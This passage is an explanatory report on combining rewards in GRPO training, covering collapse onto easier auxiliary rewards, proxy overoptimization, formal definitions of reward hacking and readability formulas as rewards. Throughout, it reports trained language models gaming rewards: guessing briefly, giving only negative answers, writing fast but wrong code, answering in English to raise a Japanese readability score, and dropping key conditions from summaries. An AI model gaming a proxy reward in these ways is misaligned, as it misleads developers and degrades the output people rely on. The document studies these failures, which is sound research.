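The cancellation occurs within single groups, but Li and colleagues also study where training ends up after many updates, using a model small enough to analyse exactly. It has two yes-or-no rewards, a *primary* one such as correctness and an *auxiliary* one such as brevity. For a given prompt, the policy can pursue the primary reward, pursue the auxiliary reward, or do something that earns neither.

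Two numbers describe the task. The *compatibility* η is the chance that a response earns both rewards at once. The *primary success rate* ρ is the chance that an attempt at the primary reward succeeds when it doesn't earn both. The behaviors then have these outcomes:

| Behavior | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the primary | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
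| Pursue the auxiliary | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Earn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An aggregation rule f combines the two rewards into one number, and f(1,0) is the total when only the primary objective is met. The rule is *symmetric* if it treats the rewards interchangeably, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1). A sum with equal weights is symmetric.

Now compare the average totals of the two rewarded behaviors. Both earn f(1,1) with probability η, so that part is the same. In the remaining cases the auxiliary behavior always earns f(0,1). The primary behavior earns the equal amount f(1,0) with probability ρ, and otherwise f(0,0). The auxiliary behavior is therefore ahead by

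(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

This gap is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and both weights equal to one half, pursuing the auxiliary reward earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.505 for pursuing the primary reward, even though attempts at the primary task succeed about nine times in ten.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the probability of the auxiliary behavior to 1, whatever probabilities the policy starts with. A symmetric rule gives the same reward for either kind of success, and the auxiliary behavior succeeds more reliably. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary behavior has a higher average advantage than the primary one at every stage. As its probability grows, each update has more examples of it to reinforce.

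The primary behavior can still become more likely at first. The update to a behavior depends on how often the policy samples it as well as on its advantage, so a common behavior with a modest advantage can grow faster than a rare one with a large advantage. In one calculation, the policy initially chose the primary behavior 45% of the time and the auxiliary one 5% of the time. The primary behavior grew until the useless one had nearly disappeared, so a developer who checked only this early phase would have thought the run was healthy. The auxiliary behavior then displaced the primary one, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates.

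Whether the drift counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer values. If the developer values primary success at v₁ and auxiliary success at v₂, the primary behavior is better exactly when ρv₁ is greater than v₂. The drift would not be reward hacking for a developer who valued a short wrong answer as highly as a long correct one, but few developers who set equal weights value the two equally.

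The proof needs strong assumptions. Both rewards are yes-or-no, the auxiliary behavior always earns the auxiliary reward, and the policy has separate adjustable probabilities for each prompt. The analysis follows the average update instead of random samples and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also describes only where training ends, and getting there may take far more updates than any real run. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, training from one starting point took a million updates to reach 99%.

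Unequal weights break the symmetry, so the theorem no longer applies. Li and colleagues computed how small the auxiliary weight must then be for the primary behavior to win, assuming that no response can earn both rewards and that groups contain eight responses. The figures below are the largest safe ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight:

| Primary success rate ρ | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, policy starts mostly primary | GRPO, policy starts mostly auxiliary |
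|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

On easy prompts, GRPO works with almost any auxiliary weight below the primary one. On hard prompts, it works over a narrower range of weights than the version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, because most groups contain no primary success, and in those groups the division cancels the auxiliary weight. At a success rate of 0.2 or lower, the auxiliary behavior came to dominate at every ratio of auxiliary to primary weight tested, down to 0.001, even when the policy mostly produced the primary behavior at the start. Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts under one set of weights, so a ratio that works for most prompts can still fail on the rest.

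### What happened to real models

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, training each for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems. The primary reward was always for a correct final answer. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens. In the other, it was for any negative final answer, to imitate a flawed automatic check. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers, so this reward almost never coincides with correctness.

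The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves in at least one of four attempts:

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Equal weights, no division by the standard deviation | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
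| Each reward normalised separately | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |

With equal weights, adding the auxiliary reward eliminated most or all of the gain from training on correctness. In the brevity setting, the models replied with only a guess, averaging nine tokens. In the other setting, at least 99.9% of final answers were negative.

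Before training, the 1.7B model gave correct answers 6.8% of the time. It showed the auxiliary behaviors less often, writing short responses 2.4% of the time and negative answers 0.7% of the time. The easier component was therefore the one the model could learn to earn reliably, not the one it earned more often at the start.

Short correct solutions exist for some of these problems, so a model could have earned both rewards. The collapse still happened because training reinforced the guess, which was the surest way to get at least one reward.

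Normalising each reward separately did not help either, although the theorem doesn't cover that method. Calculations in the small model suggest why. With a success rate of 0.9 and groups of eight, separate normalisation lets the auxiliary behavior displace even a well-established primary one when η is below about 0.18. These runs used equal weights, so they don't test the method's main advantage on all-wrong groups, which is that a small weight stays small.

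The 0.9/0.1 weighting worked in only one of the four settings. The 4B model with the flawed check reached 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with correctness-only training, and gave negative answers only 4% of the time. The same weights failed on the smaller model with the same check, and on both models with the brevity reward. One possible reason, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that the larger model learned to solve the problems sooner, leaving fewer groups in which every answer was wrong and a negative answer could get a full-sized advantage.

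In runs on the 1.7B model with the flawed check, the auxiliary weight ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the point at which the auxiliary reward came to dominate, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and only 2–3% of single attempts correct, compared with 31% after correctness-only training. A developer who stopped a low-weight run early could have wrongly concluded that the weight was safe.

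None of the KL penalty settings that Li and colleagues tried prevented collapse while still letting the models learn much. With a coefficient of 0.01, the equal-weight runs still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1, the models barely learned anything. Their own method, trust-anchored gating, did preserve most of the accuracy. It gives the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct.

The pattern also appeared in programming, where fast programs earned an auxiliary reward. With equal weights on speed and correctness, the 1.7B model's pass@4 was 0.096, compared with 0.325 when it was trained on correctness alone. For the 4B model, the scores were 0.350 and 0.593. With equal weights, both models scored lower than they had before training, because training favored programs that finished quickly but gave wrong output.

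Larger or more capable models resisted the easier reward in some settings. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with equal weights on correctness and brevity, its accuracy collapsed early, then rebounded and ended at 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. With the flawed check, the same model's accuracy matched correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 0.044. An 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, which solved 55% of its problems before training, learned under equal weights to reason within the length limit instead of guessing, but its final accuracy was still well below what it reached on correctness alone.

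The setting was partly artificial, which limits how far these results extend. Li and colleagues designed the auxiliary rewards themselves, and nobody would knowingly reward negative answers. The brevity reward is more realistic, but the mathematics runs also capped responses at 512 tokens. The untrained models averaged 479 and 497 tokens, so many of their answers probably hit the cap before reaching a conclusion. Li and colleagues found that the 30B model's accuracy before training was 5% with a 512-token cap and 68% with a cap of 8,192. The experimental setup therefore caused some of the difficulty that made correctness lose. The collapse is too large and too widespread across models to be an accident, but its frequency in these tests is weak evidence of how often ordinary training runs fail this way.

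The brevity runs also count against Lee and colleagues' claim that yes-or-no length limits are safe because the reward doesn't change with each extra token. Li and colleagues used such a limit, but GRPO compares whole responses, so those on either side of the limit still receive different rewards. Lee and colleagues' model began with 88.8% accuracy on their test, so it probably produced far fewer groups in which every response was wrong.

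### When the weight has only a small effect

Liu and colleagues examined the same question with a model that could already do the task. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The weight on correctness stayed at 1 while they tried four weights on length. These are the results on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, where the untrained model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses:

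| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the length weight barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. That rate rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, and at least 95% of responses still complied. Liu and colleagues conclude that reducing the easier reward's weight changes which reward training favors only if the weight is small enough to offset the difference in difficulty, and that even this may not be enough.

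AIME accuracy rose as the length weight fell, by 3.1 points under GRPO and 1.6 under GDPO. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of this size could be noise, though the steady rise under GRPO suggests a small but real effect. Average accuracy across five mathematics tests changed by about a point at most.

The training curves help explain why the weight matters so little. With a smaller version of the model and equal weights, both GRPO and GDPO brought the length reward to its maximum within about the first 100 of 500 steps, while correctness dipped. Once almost every response is within the limit, the length reward hardly varies and has little influence at any weight. Some methods handle this change by adjusting the weights during training. A fixed weight therefore mainly affects how quickly the model learns to be brief.

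The untrained 7B model already solved 93.6% of the problems on an easier test, and 4,000 tokens leaves room for real reasoning. In the two-reward model's terms, both the success rate and the compatibility were high. The language model still learned to satisfy the easier component first, but it could do so without giving up much of the harder one, and its responses did not collapse to nine-token guesses.

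### Readability as the easier component

A readability score is easier to raise than a reader's understanding. Common formulas measure little more than sentence and word length, so a summariser can improve its score on any paper by writing shorter sentences with shorter words. To improve understanding, it has to identify the finding, keep the conditions that limit it, and explain both. *RepQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models to answer patients' questions, scoring the answers on reading level and medical jargon. Readability improved greatly, but the answers often became less accurate because the models oversimplified. In a more extreme case, a Llama model that Ichihara and colleagues trained for translation with ordinary GRPO raised its Japanese readability score by writing in English.

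The summariser's scores are continuous, so exact ties are rare, but near-ties have almost the same effect. Suppose the developer distrusts the readability score and gives it a weight of 0.1, with 0.9 on preference. For one difficult paper, the reward model gives all the summaries similar preference scores, with a standard deviation of 0.005, while their readability scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.0045 for preference and 0.02 for readability. If the two scores are uncorrelated, readability has an influence of 0.98 on this paper, despite having a ninth of preference's weight.

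Adding a direct test of understanding would not remove the problem. Qiu and colleagues evaluate answers by having a second model use them to answer multiple-choice questions. A developer could add a similar test as a third component, worth 1 if the second model can identify the main finding from the summary and 0 if it can't. On papers that the summariser usually explains well, the groups would contain both successes and failures, so the weight on the test would affect the update. On the densest papers, every summary in a group might fail, in which case the test would contribute nothing and the update would depend only on readability and preference.

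The developer can estimate this risk before training by sampling groups from the untrained summariser and counting those in which no summary passes. If there are few such groups, a low weight on readability may be enough, as it nearly was for Liu and colleagues' length reward. If there are many, lowering that weight further will do little under sum-then-normalise unless the preference score varies enough to outweigh readability.

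## What a weighted sum does with a proxy

Suppose the developer of the summariser has made readability and preference vary equally within each group, and neither is much easier to raise than the other. The reward still doesn't include the target, which is that readers understand the research correctly. Training reinforces whatever raises the two proxies, including features that don't help readers understand.

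### Selecting for quality also selects for error

Each component equals the quality it stands for plus an error:

readability score = ease of reading + e₁
preference score = judgment of real raters + e₂

An error is positive when the score is too generous to a summary and negative when it is too harsh. The total is then

R = (w₁ × ease + w₂ × judgment) + (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂)

Call the first bracket Q and the second E. GRPO uses only R, so a good summary and an overrated one can get the same advantage. Under the simplified update used earlier, the average of any quantity changes by η times its covariance with the advantage. If Q and E are independent, one update changes their averages by

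Q: η × Var(Q) / std(R)
E: η × Var(E) / std(R)

Both changes are positive. Training therefore raises the errors along with the quality, in proportion to their variances.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the matching formula for a single response. If quality Q and error E are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores x above average has an expected quality x × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) above average. With standard deviations of 0.08 for quality and 0.04 for error, a summary that scores 0.10 above average is on average 0.08 better, and the other 0.02 is error. Choosing the top-scoring response from a larger set increases its expected error, but slowly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that if errors are no more extreme than normally distributed ones, the top-scoring response out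 of K has an average error of at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations. This limit is 2.0 standard deviations for 8 responses and 2.9 for 64.

Independent error of this kind wastes part of the training but doesn't make quality fall, because expected quality still rises with the total. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found an exception when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The highest totals then come almost entirely from huge errors, so as selection gets stricter, the expected quality of the selected responses drops back to the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that one open reward model gave to 16,000 generated texts, but found a roughly normal distribution. The summariser's scores run from 0 to 1, so huge errors are impossible in its case.

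The more likely problem is that the errors aren't independent. If everything in the total other than the target T counts as error, the covariance of T with the total is Var(T) + Cov(T, error). When Cov(T, error) is below −Var(T), this sum is negative and the update lowers the target. This can happen when the summaries that mislead readers most are also the ones the scores overrate most, as with the blood-pressure summary that left out the dose.

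### A wrong exchange rate and a blind spot

Let the target be the share of questions about a paper that readers would answer correctly after reading the summary. The developer doesn't have this number during training. An early version of the model writes summaries A, B and C, and D appears only later:

| Summary | Readability | Preference | Target | Total, readability weight 0.5 | Total, readability weight 0.18 |
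|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.650 | 0.682 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.669 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.775 | 0.663 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 0.860 | 0.770 |

A explains the study plainly, B is accurate but dense, and C is very easy to read because it contains little information. With equal weights, C gets the highest combined reward. GRPO assigns advantages of +1.22 to C, 0 to A and −1.22 to B, and the correlation between the advantage and the target is −0.5.

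If readability has weight w and preference has weight 1 − w, the totals are 0.70 − 0.10w for A, 0.75 − 0.45w for B and 0.60 + 0.35w for C. A beats B if w is above 1/7 and beats C if w is below 2/9, so A wins only when w is between about 0.14 and 0.22. Even in that range, its lead is small. At a weight of 0.18, A leads B by 0.013, so an error of 0.02 in either summary's preference score could change the winner.

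Normalising the scores and then summing them with equal weights also picks A, because in this group it amounts to a readability weight of about 0.19. It picks A by luck, since the spread of the scores does not measure what readers understand. If A and C swapped target values, this method would still pick A.

Then the model starts to write summaries like D, which omit the dose and the type of patient and state the finding confidently. D scores higher than A on both components, so it beats A at every weight and under any other rule that gives a higher total for a higher score on either component, including normalise-then-sum. The developer can avoid D only by cutting the readability weight below about 0.04. B then wins, but its target value is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for A.

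With C, the exchange rate was wrong and a different weight corrected it. But neither score falls when a summary like D leaves out whom the drug helped, so the developer needs another measurement. Suppose an accuracy check gives A 0.9 and D 0.2, and readability and preference share the remaining weight equally. A then scores higher overall than D once the check has more than about 23% of the weight.

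### What counts as a hackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a target are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_target(π) > J_target(π′)

In other words, there is some change of policy that raises the proxy and lowers the target.

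Almost every proxy fails this test. Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and consider every policy, including random ones. They prove that a proxy and a target are then hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The three early summaries show why randomness matters. At a readability weight of 0.16, the total ranks A, B and C in the correct order. But switching from a policy that writes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time to one that always writes B raises the average total from 0.673 to 0.678 and lowers the average target from 0.64 to 0.60. A language model is a randomised policy, so a weighted sum of proxies will be hackable at practically any weights.

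If the set of policies is finite, there is more room for error, and moderately wrong weights can be harmless when the options are few and distinct. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms and whose reward is a weighted sum over the rooms it cleans. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal weights are safe. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, equal weights are hackable, because they give a higher reward for cleaning the first two rooms (really worth 2.5) than for cleaning only the third (really worth 3).

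Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training might never reach. Li and colleagues use a narrower version for combined rewards, which requires the failure to occur at the policy that maximises the total. At a weight of 0.16, that policy always writes A when only A, B and C are available, so hacking in this sense occurs only once D is added.

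*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that omit something people value. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy rewards only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the optimiser could trade any remaining amount for more of a rewarded attribute. The paper also proves that people end up arbitrarily badly off, whatever the proxy's weights, under three assumptions: the optimiser pushes the proxy as high as it can go, some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

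Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the proxy rewards revenue and engagement equally. Total value starts at 16 and rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. It then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The proxy rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when total value has peaked.

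A summary has a similar limit, since words used to explain terms can't also be used to state conditions. But a summary can't state fewer than zero conditions, which limits the damage, and real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its size.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking meant to separate reasonable proxies from arbitrary ones. It calls a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the behavior of a *base policy*, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few automated cars were trained to improve traffic flow, with average speed as the proxy.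 Higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers, but the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up the highway and left the cars on the ramps stuck.

The correlation can reverse when the model learns new behavior during training. At a readability weight of 0.16, the total's correlation with the target is 0.95 across A, B and C, but adding D changes it to −0.48. A developer who chose this weight by testing the untrained model's summaries on readers would have had good evidence for it, but the choice would have been wrong once the model learned to produce D.

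Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee. The true reward improves if the gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. When r is 0.6 and χ² is 1, the proxy has to gain more than 0.8 standard deviations. They also trained a language model on a small reward model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose to 16.94 with a penalty based on χ² and to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty. Both penalty results come from the best of a range of settings, and choosing the best setting requires some measurement of the true reward.

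### When a second score helps

Suppose J scores measure the same quality, and their errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the error in their average:

σ² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ)

Averaging two scores with independent errors halves the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging two scores leaves 75% of the variance, averaging five leaves 60%, and no number of scores can bring it below 50%.

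If each score's error consists of a shared part c and a part of its own, any weights that add up to 1 leave c in the total at full size. Nor can c be detected from the scores alone, because they would all be the same if the true quality were higher by any quantity h and every error were lower by h. Two scores that agree on a summary may therefore both be wrong by the same amount, and finding this out requires outside evidence, such as readers' answers to questions.

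Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found both effects in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 summaries was best. Averaging five models made training more robust, especially when they came from separate pretraining runs, but it did not remove errors that all five shared. Summaries became too short when summarisers were trained for factual consistency and too long when they were trained for general summary quality. Those two kinds of score would probably complement each other, since their length errors go in opposite directions.

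The same reasoning applies to the summariser, although its two components measure different qualities. A readability formula may overrate a string of short, disconnected sentences, which would get a lower score from a good preference model. In a weighted sum, however, the preference score corrects the error only if its weighted drop is larger than the weighted gain in readability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, describes a sum in which the model earned points for grounding whether or not its answer was correct. The sum shaped behavior better than correctness alone, but the model learned to exploit the independently awarded points.

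A second score can also count the same thing twice. Suppose raters like easy texts, so that the preference score contains 0.4 times the readability score plus a part unrelated to it. With equal weights, the total is

0.5 × readability + 0.5 × (0.4 × readability + the rest) = 0.7 × readability + 0.5 × the rest

Readability's real weight is 0.7. A developer who knows about the overlap can correct for it by lowering the weight on readability. But the readability formula's errors also have a weight of 0.7, and the preference score does not offset them where the two scores overlap.

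### Why the right weight changes during training

An untrained summariser may write sentences so dense that almost any increase in its readability score helps readers. Once the text is clear, further increases come mostly from removing content. The score then stops tracking the target, and a weight that was right early in training can be harmful later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this precise with an attribute's *sensitivity*, the value gained per unit of the limited resource. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement have sensitivities of 0.5 and the other two attributes about 0.07, so rewarding only the first pair is right. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and beyond that the omitted pair has the higher sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the most sensitive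 attributes, and updating the choice often enough, keeps improving the outcome until the sensitivities even out. The proof assumes an optimiser that wastes nothing and moves slowly, and people who can judge the current state.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an extreme case of rewarding a means to an end. An agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one, which gives far more reward but requires it to spend a very long time elsewhere. Even a small reward for the intermediate goal can make staying there the best policy. Readability is also a means to an end, but a summariser writes a single response and has no such wait, so this case is weak evidence about how small the readability weight needs to be.

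Gao and colleagues first measured how a proxy loses touch with its target as training continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the initial policy, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

true score = d × (α − β log d)

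where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse.

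Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of human-style comparisons used to train a reward model from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain in true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If it were exactly proportional, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak gain by only about 25%. The distance a policy can usefully move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model to supply the true scores. They selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

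Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same change when using GRPO to train a policy on a weighted sum. They computed the reward from a list of weighted criteria for each question, with a language model judging which ones a response met. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for. On medical questions, the share of this credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

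The better judge reduced the error in each component, but the list of criteria still left out some qualities. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The difference between C and D appears here too, since improving the scores and their weights doesn't capture a quality that no component measures.

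Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, changed the reward during training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on mental health counselling and on creative writing, using a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean. When the reward model's score was the only reward, that score kept rising, but the score on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

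In a second set of runs, another language model read samples of the output every five steps and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. Each penalty took 0.5 off the reward of any response that showed the habit, and was dropped when the habit disappeared from the samples. The final benchmark scores, 3.80 and 60.5, were higher than any that training on the reward model alone had reached. Both were slightly below their peaks of 3.92 and 62.1, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not quite stop it.

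## Readability scores as a reward

The developer of the summariser needs a number for readability, and the choice of score matters as much as the weight on it. The best-known option is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a formula that researchers derived in 1975 for US Navy personnel. It estimates the school grade a reader would need:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

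A lower grade means an easier text, so a developer who uses it as a reward has to reverse its sign.

### What the formula measures

Here are three ways of reporting the blood-pressure trial, with their grades:

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, but only at the higher dose. | 16 | 1 | 23 | 7.6 |
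| The drug lowered blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It did so only at the higher dose. | 18 | 2 | 25 | 4.3 |
| The drug lowered blood pressure. The patients had kidney disease. Some took a higher dose. | 15 | 3 | 21 | 2.9 |

The original sentence has a grade of 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × (23/16) − 15.59 = 7.6. Splitting it in two keeps the meaning and lowers the grade to 4.3. The choppy version has the lowest grade, but it is misleading. Each of its sentences is consistent with the trial, but nothing connects the dose with the effect, so a reader would probably conclude that the drug works at any dose. If these three versions formed a GRPO group and readability were the only reward, their advantages would be −1.35, +0.31 and +1.04, and the update would favor the choppy version most.

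The choppy version scores 4.7 grades lower than the original, and 4.3 of those grades come from its shorter sentences. The words in the two versions are almost equally long. Changing "higher" to "lower" in the original would reverse the finding but leave the grade at 7.6. Putting the words in random order would also leave the grade unchanged.

The formula's designers fitted it to comprehension scores, and in ordinary writing long words and long sentences tend to go with difficult content. But the writers weren't trying to lower the grade the formula assigns, whereas a model trained on it is rewarded for doing so.

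### Formulas, trained models and judges

Most traditional readability formulas combine a measure of word difficulty with sentence length. They are quick to compute, and anyone can see why a text got its score.

A trained readability model learns from texts that people have labelled by difficulty. One example, README++, predicts a text's level on the six-point European scale for language learners. A language-model judge needs no such training, because the developer asks a general model to rate a text from 0 to 100 or to assign it a school level. Both can respond to vocabulary, structure and content in ways that a formula can't, but it is harder to find out what determines their scores. A judge also has to generate an answer for every text, which takes a lot of compute when a training run produces millions of responses.

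### How well the scores match readers

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compares all three kinds of score with human judgments of difficulty on five English datasets. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It omits the signs because some of the scales run in opposite directions.

| Score | Summaries of research papers | Literary and factual excerpts | Explanations by GPT-4 | Explanations by people | School science |
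|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Number of difficult words | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| README++ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Judge choosing one of three levels | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The Flesch-Kincaid grade does worst on the summaries of research papers, which are the texts closest to what the summariser writes. Its correlation of 0.15 there means that it puts roughly six in ten pairs from different levels in the right order, compared with five in ten for guessing. Counting difficult words works better than the Flesch-Kincaid grade on four of the five datasets. The judge does best on most of them, though even a correlation of 0.73 leaves a good deal of disagreement.

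Belem and colleagues also looked at the reasons people gave for 90 of their judgments. Vocabulary came up most often. People also called a text elementary because it used examples or analogies, and advanced because it assumed background knowledge. A good analogy doesn't raise a text's score on a readability formula, and may lower it because the analogy takes a long sentence.

The better scores also have weaknesses as rewards. One trained model, meant to rate clarity and coherence, came last of the 23 scores, possibly because it put nearly every text in the same class. Such a score would hardly separate the summaries in a group. The judge that rated texts from 0 to 100 tended to give lower ratings to texts containing numbers and names, so a summariser trained on such a judge could raise its reward by leaving out a detail such as the dose. On the school science texts, 81% of this judge's ratings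 fell on three values, so many responses in a group would tie.

These correlations also make the scores look better suited to GRPO than they are, because they compare texts on many different subjects. GRPO compares summaries of the same paper, so a useful reward has to distinguish better and worse ways of writing the same content. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readability scores can do this. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, reading 162 paragraphs from newspaper articles. Language teachers had simplified every paragraph, and each participant saw either the original or the simplified version at random. For each paragraph, the researchers measured how far simplification changed a readability score, and how far it changed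 the time readers spent on each word, the share of words they skipped and how often their eyes jumped back. A good score should change most for the paragraphs where simplification made reading easier by the largest amount.

Most of the 20 scoring methods failed this test. The methods included traditional formulas, two commercial systems used in schools and six language models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their correlations with the change in reading were generally low and often not statistically significant, and newer methods did no better than older ones. (The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones might do better.) Simple properties of words predicted reading ease better than most of the methods. The best predictor overall was average *surprisal*, which for each word is

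−log₂ (probability of the word given the words before it)

with a small language model supplying the probabilities. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues dropped the pairing and compared paragraphs on different subjects, most readability scores did better, especially the formulas. The formulas therefore seem to be picking up the topic as well as the writing, and within a GRPO group the topic is always the same.

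Rewarding low surprisal could still be risky. The condition that limits a finding is often the least predictable part of a sentence, so a model could lower a summary's average surprisal by leaving the condition out.

Native speakers read simplified text about 12 milliseconds per word faster, and non-native speakers 32. But Gruteke Klein and colleagues point to several studies in which adult native speakers understood texts almost equally well despite substantial differences in reading ease. Even a score that predicted reading ease perfectly could therefore fail to measure what the developer wants to improve.

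### Readable translations that are not translations

In the clearest case of a readability reward going wrong, mentioned earlier, a Llama model switched to English when asked for Japanese. Ichihara and colleagues trained models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese or Chinese, and combined two rewards. One was BLEURT, a trained model that scores how closely a translation matches a reference. The other was a readability score from either jReadability, designed for teaching Japanese, or TRank, a trained model that covers many languages. TRank gives higher scores to harder texts, so the researchers reversed its sign during training.

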